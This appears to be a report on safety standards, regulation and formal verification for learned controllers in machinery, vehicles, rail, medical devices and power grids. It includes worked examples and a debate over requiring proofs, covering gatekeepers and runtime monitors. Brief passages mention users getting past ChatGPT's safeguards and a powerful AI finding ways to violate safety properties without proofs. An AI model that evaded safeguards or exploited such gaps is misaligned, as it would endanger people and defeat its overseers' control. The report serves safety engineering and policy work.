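TR 5469 gives several reasons why learned models are hard to verify. One is the lack of a written specification, which is also a known problem in aviation. Engineers also can't test each safety measure separately, because a change such as adding images of wheelchairs to the training data may affect how a network responds to bicycles. Finally, operating conditions may drift away from those in the training data.

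Its annex goes through the techniques of IEC 61508 one by one and describes formal proof as possible to some extent but "hardly possible for the whole AI application", because of the size of the code. That is still fair for a network that processes camera images but too pessimistic for a small controller, as the certified ten-variable drone shows, though that proof covered the drone's equations and not its compiled code.

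TR 5469 is more positive about using control theory around the learned part. It explains that limiting a controller's output often isn't enough, since a moving system doesn't respond instantly. For example, capping the pendulum's motor command at 0.5 doesn't cap its speed, because small pushes in time with the swing add up. The report recommends barrier functions for such systems.

The same committee has been developing ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts, to turn this guidance into requirements, with explanations and examples. It was still a draft in 2025, so developers should check its status before relying on it.

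### Machinery and robots

EU Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Machines with such systems built in need the same assessment. It is debatable whether this wording covers networks that stay fixed after training.

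The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system never make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. A barrier certificate could prove this kind of property, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a method.

Manufacturers usually show compliance through harmonised standards, which give a legal presumption that a product meets the corresponding requirements. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) notes that IEC 61508 isn't harmonised under any EU product directive, although a manufacturer can use it to support a declaration of conformity. Machine builders more often use two standards derived from it, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061. The consolidated edition of IEC 62061 (IEC, 2026) includes requirements for independence in software verification.

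IEC 62061 stops at SIL 3 because machinery rarely needs more risk reduction than that. IEC 61508 highly recommends formal proof only at SIL 4, so developers of ordinary machines never have to justify omitting formal proof.

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the central standard for industrial robots. It sets reliability requirements for safety functions such as stopping and limiting speed. Manufacturers support their claims with a risk assessment, reliability calculations and tests, but formal proof is optional.

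These rules largely assume that a robot is safe once it stops, which isn't true of a robot that has to balance, such as a humanoid. A pendulum one metre long that leans 6 degrees from upright when its motor loses power will lean 57 degrees about a second later. An ISO group has been drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. The balance controller on such a robot helps keep people safe, so evidence about its region of attraction, such as the largest push from which it can recover, would be much more useful than on a robot arm bolted to the floor.

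### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Its safety levels run from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D, and depend on how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily the driver could prevent harm. The 2018 edition makes no recommendation for or against formal verification of software units at ASIL A and B. It recommends it at C and D, but no level has the stronger rating of "highly recommended".

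ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults, and a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but can't handle a situation. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both to AI. It requires a structured safety argument, supported by evidence about data, training, testing and monitoring in use. That evidence can include a formal proof, but the standard doesn't require one.

Vehicle approval itself depends on UN regulations in many countries. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, contains a requirement precise enough to prove. If another vehicle cuts in with enough warning, and the car is closing on it at v metres per second, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than

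v/12 + 0.35 seconds.

At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the formula gives 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. It allows 0.35 seconds to react and then braking at 6 metres per second squared. An engineer could use a verifier to check a controller for every speed and gap in this range. The regulation instead relies on an audit of the manufacturer's safety concept and on tests, which also cover the sensors and brakes.

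The UN's vehicle forum has also prepared a broader regulation on automated driving. It is based on the manufacturer's safety case, with audits, tests and monitoring on the road, so it too lets the manufacturer choose the mathematical evidence.

### Rail

Of the four sectors, rail has the standards that most strongly recommend formal proof. The European standard EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023 and kept its system of technique tables. EN 50128 recommended formal proof at SIL 1 and 2 and highly recommended it at SIL 3 and 4. Formal proof wasn't compulsory even at SIL 3 and 4, where a developer could combine a set of required tests with formal proof, static analysis or an analysis of the effects of software errors.

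Railway companies have used formal proofs for decades. Engineers developed the safety software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Métro, opened in 1998, with the B method, which requires a proof of each step from specification to program. Rail signalling suits such methods because much of it is logic with finitely many states. A section of track is either occupied or free, and a signal shows one of a few indications. A learned controller that drives a train smoothly would be much harder to prove correct, so the success of proofs in signalling is only weak evidence that they would work for such a controller.

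### Medical devices that act on the body

An automated insulin system measures a patient's glucose and adjusts the dose, so patient and device form a closed loop. A model of the patient is much less certain than a model of a pendulum, because meals, exercise and illness change how the body responds to insulin.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts closed-loop treatment systems in Class III, its highest risk class, so an independent body must review them. In the United States, the rule for interoperable insulin controllers, 21 CFR 862.1356, requires clinical performance data. The international software standard, IEC 62304, requires more documentation and checking as the possible harm increases, but not formal proof.

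Another standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers devices that control a bodily function in a closed loop. It describes their response in terms such as settling time and overshoot, which a Lyapunov function or contraction metric can bound. But such a bound would apply only to the model of the patient, which is one reason clinical data remain necessary.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for AI in safety components. The text adopted in 2024 defines a safety component as a part of a product that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. AI in such a component is high-risk if the product falls under one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I and needs an independent conformity assessment.

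The provider must then manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, provide instructions, allow human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A proof could support a robustness claim, but none of these duties requires one.

The 2024 text applies these duties directly to machinery and medical devices. For road vehicles, rail and aviation, they take effect only through later changes to each sector's rules. Machine builders lobbied to move into the second group, so they need to check the amended list before relying on the original.

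The 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties to two dates, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic management and electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I.

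### The sectors compared

| Sector | Trigger | Evidence named | Place of formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| General industry (IEC 61508) | A safety function with a SIL | Techniques listed for each level | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 |
| Machinery and robots | A hazard that a control system has to reduce; independent assessment if self-evolving AI ensures safety | Risk assessment, reliability calculations, tests | Optional; at most recommended through IEC 61508 |
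| Road vehicles | An ASIL for the function; UN approval for automated driving | Safety argument, audit, track and road tests | Recommended at ASIL C and D |
| Rail | A SIL for the software | Approved combinations of techniques | Highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4, with alternatives |
| Automated insulin dosing | The device's risk class and the harm its software could do | Clinical data, software documentation, tests | Optional |

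### A factory robot with a learned speed controller

Suppose a mobile robot carries parts through a factory where people walk, and a neural network chooses its speed, up to 2 metres per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A person may walk towards it at 1.6 metres per second. At speed v, the robot can stop before they meet if the gap between them is at least

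0.16 + 0.9v + 0.25v² metres.

This gives 1.31 metres at a speed of 1 and 2.96 metres at full speed. Suppose the risk assessment puts this protection at SIL 2.

If nothing else limits the speed, the network is the safety function, at Level A1 in TR 5469. The manufacturer has to show that the network never chooses a speed too high for the current gap. If the network receives only the gap and current speed as numbers, a verifier can check every combination, and the resulting proof would be the best available evidence about the network. The laser scanner, computer and brakes also have to meet SIL 2, because the proof doesn't cover them.

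If the network works from camera images, nobody can write down which images show a person 1.31 metres away. TR 5469 describes a similar warehouse robot, whose network estimates distances from camera images to trigger a protective stop. It puts the network in Class II and suggests accuracy measurements, statistical analysis and independent review. The rest of the stop function follows existing standards.

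Now add an independent limiter, with its own safety-rated scanner and speed sensor, that brakes whenever the gap is about to become too small. The evidence that the manufacturer needs changes considerably:

| | Network alone | With an independent limiter |
|---|---|---|
| What has to meet SIL 2 | The network and everything it depends on | The limiter, its sensors and the brakes |
| What to show about the network | A safe speed for every input | That it can't interfere with the limiter, and how often it triggers it |
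| Independent assessment under Regulation 2023/1230 | Required if the network counts as self-evolving | Not triggered by the network, since it no longer ensures safety |
| Best use of formal proof | The network's choice of speed | The limiter's short formula and code |

The network's quality still matters, because a limiter can fail unnoticed. At the upper limit for SIL 2, a fleet of 100 robots running constantly would have about 0.9 dangerous limiter failures a year. If technicians test each limiter once a year, a failure goes unnoticed for six months on average. A network that outputs an unsafe speed every hour would almost certainly do so during that time. One that does so once in 10 years would have about a 5% chance, or about one unprotected error every 23 years across the fleet. Because of this indirect effect on safety, Level C may describe the network better than Level D.

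The limiter also has to cover the right danger. If it only enforces the top speed of 2 metres per second, the network still controls whether the robot slows down near people, and the manufacturer has to prove as much about the network as before. The same is true if the robot balances on two wheels and falls over when the limiter cuts the power.

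## Whether proof should be a condition of deployment

No rule in the last two sections makes a formal proof compulsory for a learned controller. Some AI researchers think the law should do so, at least where a failure could be catastrophic. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures are too rare or too severe to find by testing.
2. A proof covers every case in its domain.
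3. A proof is much easier to check than to find.
4. Whoever wants to deploy a system can therefore bear the burden of finding the proof, and a regulator only has to check it.

### The case for requiring proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the limits of testing with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. That is too few miles to conclude with 95% confidence that the car fails less than once in a million miles, which would take about three million miles without a failure, as calculated in the section on coverage. The result also stops applying if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars. Testing is weaker still against an opponent who searches for whatever the testers missed. Users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release,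 even though it had gone through months of detailed evaluation.

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues for proof on logical grounds. Because a computer has finitely many states, if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. This is true of the formal model of the computer, but the argument doesn't limit the length of the proof, so a property can hold even though its shortest proof is too long for anyone to find.

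Checking proofs is the easy part of the scheme. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, can be written in only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI can therefore write both a program and its proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker.

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposed rule to drug approval, where a company has to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it can sell a medicine. For AI, the hardware would enforce the rule by running only programs that come with a proof, so a drone whose software lacked one would not take off. The comparison supports placing the burden of evidence on the developer, but not requiring formal proof, since drug regulators accept statistical evidence from clinical trials.

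They also expect that most programs deployed under such a rule would not be neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover an algorithm and then rewrite it as conventional code. A learned controller would therefore be replaced before deployment rather than certified.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader family of methods, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three parts:

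- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which provides evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For the pendulum, the world model is the law of motion plus a limit on outside pushes. The specification might be that the rod never swings past 60 degrees, and the verifier could be a program like alpha-beta-CROWN.

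Besides a proof that nothing will go wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept a weaker guarantee, either a proven upper limit on the probability of harm or an estimate of that limit that becomes correct with enough computing. One way to prove such a limit is with a supermartingale, the counterpart of an energy function for systems with random behaviour. This function is never negative, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. If it starts at 0.01 and is at least 1 at every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%.

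They would place the burden of proof on developers only above some threshold of risk or capability, and they want society to decide how much risk is acceptable. They cite bridges as a precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This shows the value of theory, but engineers achieved the lower rate with calculated estimates and safety margins, not machine-checked proofs.

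### What the Safeguarded AI programme has done

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds research, has been testing these ideas since 2024. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began under David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI's output take effect only after verification, and to demonstrate it on real problems. ARIA (2024) gave the example of balancing Britain's electricity grid, which had cost £7 billion in 2022/3, so even small improvements could save a lot.

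The programme has since moved away from physical control. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme then dropped its planned second round of physical applications, though first-round projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that this work had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, which AI progress had since disproved.

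Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million went to software tools for modelling and proof. The applications now start with cybersecurity, where ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million.

Some of the funded work still concerns certificates for physical systems. ARIA granted about £1.17 million to Zeroth Research, a non-profit, for software that generates and checks these certificates. According to Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees*, the team's biggest challenge is that more complex systems require more computation.

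SAGEflex, the project closest to a physical controller, coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the grid. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* attributes grid operators' reluctance to adopt learned controllers to a lack of safety guarantees. The project has produced a training method that accounts for network limits, and has shown that data centres could help steady the grid's frequency if a learned controller adjusted their processors' power use. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* presents both as research results and claims no formal safety proof for either.

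The programme runs until the end of 2027, and ARIA has not yet announced a physical plant run by a learned controller with a proof. So far, then, the programme provides no evidence that a legal requirement for proof would be workable for such controllers. The change of direction does not show that the requirement would be unworkable either, because ARIA gave other reasons for the change.

### Objection: the proof covers only a model

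Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof covers every case in a model but not everything that can cause an accident in the world. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the failure risk to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

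Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious AI threats well enough for a proof. In 2022, a leading cell simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. He argues that researchers would have to simulate whole human bodies for years to predict precisely how a new virus affects people. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly likens one such proposal to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

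Ammann answers these objections in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it includes everything that can happen. For example, the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking only whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This test doesn't require simulating a body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

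Her second answer is a runtime monitor that switches to a backup when observations depart from the model. The guarantee depends on the model being right, and the monitor checks whether it is. A reader who commented on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* overlooked this dependence and called monitoring an excellent idea but pointless if there really were a guarantee. The monitor still depends on its own sensors and timing.

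The objection is much weaker for a well-modelled actuator. An engineer can measure how a motor or battery responds and put a limit on the error. Dickson also doubts that anyone can collect enough data about the starting conditions, and cites a map of one-millionth of a human brain that took up 1.4 petabytes. But a motor's state may be only a few numbers, and the proof can allow for errors in measuring them. Ammann herself limits the approach to areas that science understands well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate. She includes electricity grids and excludes chatbots. The objection remains strong wherever the actuator works among people, because a model of a robot arm doesn't predict who will reach into its path.

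### Objection: the specification misses the harm

Critics doubt that anyone can write down everything that "safe" should mean. Ammann replies that the specification can list states the system must not enter, without capturing human preferences in general. She also points out that outsiders can look for gaps in a written specification, which they can't easily do with goals that exist only in a network's training. In a Simplex arrangement, the main controller may not need a safety proof of its own.

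For physical equipment, much of the specification already exists as limits on speed, temperature, voltage or force. But an engineer can still leave out a limit that matters, as the battery example below shows.

### Objection: checking is not so cheap, and finding may be impossible

A program can check a proof quickly, but a regulator also has to judge the model and the specification. Ammann acknowledges that as AI automates more of the proof, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit.

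The regulator also needs to know that the machine on site matches the one in the proof. Dickson argues that this would take intensive, continuous physical inspections. Ammann proposes linking the proof to the device with cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware. This would work for code, but a signature can't show that a brake has worn out, so machines with moving parts would still need inspection and maintenance.

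Finding the proof is the larger obstacle for learned controllers. In the experiments described earlier, proofs for systems without special structure reached only ten state variables. Ammann accepts in the programme thesis that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may not be tractable, and suggests training a certificate alongside the controller, or certifying a main controller, a monitor and a backup as one system. A good model of each actuator doesn't remove this obstacle, because a grid has thousands of actuators.

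### Objection: a narrow proof creates false confidence

Even a valid proof can mislead people about how safe a machine is. Dickson warns against mistaking a bug-free program for a machine that behaves well. Ammann replies that guaranteed safe AI doesn't promise complete safety and should supplement other methods.

That reply works for research, but a legal requirement changes what applicants want from a proof. A company that needs a proof to sell its product has a reason to choose the easiest domain and the weakest property that the regulator will accept. The result could be vacuous, like the examples in the section on coverage. Better models don't solve this problem, so any rule that requires a proof also has to specify the property and the domain.

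### Three rules for a grid battery

Suppose a neural network earns money by trading electricity, using a group of batteries it controls that can supply or absorb 1 gigawatt (GW). The grid's frequency has to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50 hertz, and a shortfall of 1 GW makes it fall by 0.2 hertz per second. Apart from the batteries, supply and demand may differ by up to 0.8 GW, and no other plant can respond for 15 minutes.

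If the network charges the batteries at full power during a shortfall of 0.8 GW, the total shortfall is 1.8 GW. The frequency then falls by 0.36 hertz per second and passes the limit in 1.4 seconds. A regulator could respond to this danger with any of three rules:

| Rule | What the applicant has to show | Main cost | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof for the whole controller | The network keeps the frequency within limits from every permitted state | A network small enough to verify, and a new proof after every retraining | Imbalances above 0.8 GW; faulty sensors and batteries |
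| Proof for a limiter only | The limiter keeps the frequency within limits, whatever the network does | Battery capacity that the network can't use | The same, and poor decisions by the network within the limits |
| Statistical evidence with monitoring | Failures are rare in trials and simulations | Long trials, or a simulator that someone has to validate | Rare events and changed conditions |

**Proof for the whole controller.** If the network receives only the frequency and the batteries' charge, a current verifier may well be able to check it. A network that coordinates thousands of separate batteries is far beyond what anyone has certified without special structure, so the operator would have to use a simpler controller and might lose much of the benefit. That loss could be large, since AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts the cost of Britain's cautious approach to balancing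 supply and demand at over £3 billion a year. But the proof could also show that the network itself settles the frequency smoothly, which a limiter can't guarantee.

The proof could cover only the limiter. Suppose the limiter needs half a second to measure the frequency and respond. The frequency can fall by 0.18 hertz in that time, so the limiter must act at 49.68 hertz. It then discharges the batteries at full power, which is more than the largest shortfall, so the frequency rises. The same argument covers a surplus. The proof takes a few lines, and the operator can retrain the network without redoing it.

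However, this proof assumes that the batteries can always deliver 1 GW, and the network may have sold all the stored energy before the shortfall begins. The limiter therefore also has to reserve enough charge for 15 minutes at full power, or 250 megawatt-hours, and keep the same amount of space free for a surplus. The operator can't trade with that capacity. Building the limiter also costs money. As a rough comparison, ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists about £2.5 to £3.5 million per team for security software with machine-checked proofs, though that software is probably much more complex than this limiter.

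Suppose an operator relies on statistical evidence from a monitored trial instead of a proof, and a large shortfall occurs once a month. After a year with no failures, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that the controller fails in less than 22% of shortfalls. Lowering that bound to below one in a thousand takes the 2,995 failure-free runs calculated earlier, or about 250 years. A simulator could produce that many runs quickly, but the result would then depend on a model of the grid, just as a proof does.

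Monitoring doesn't close the gap either, because nobody watching a screen can react within 1.4 seconds, and an automatic response fast enough to help is itself a limiter without a proof. But trials and monitoring do cover some things that both proofs leave out, such as how real sensors fail, how batteries age and how well the network trades.

For this battery, a proof for the limiter is the best legal minimum. It deals with the sudden failure that trials are unlikely to reveal, and it takes much less work than verifying the whole network. The operator would still need trial data to show that the batteries and sensors perform as assumed in the proof. A limiter may not be enough where no simple backup can keep the system safe, as with a robot that has to balance. For such systems, requiring a proof for the whole controller could amount to a ban until verifiers improve.

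The regulator also has to decide who sets the assumed shortfall of 0.8 GW. It should be the grid operator or the regulator itself. An applicant would gain from choosing a low figure, because a smaller assumed shortfall requires less reserve. If the real shortfall is 1.2 GW and the network is charging at full power, the frequency drops from 49.68 to 49.46 hertz before the limiter can respond. The grid has then passed its limit, even though the proof is still correct.
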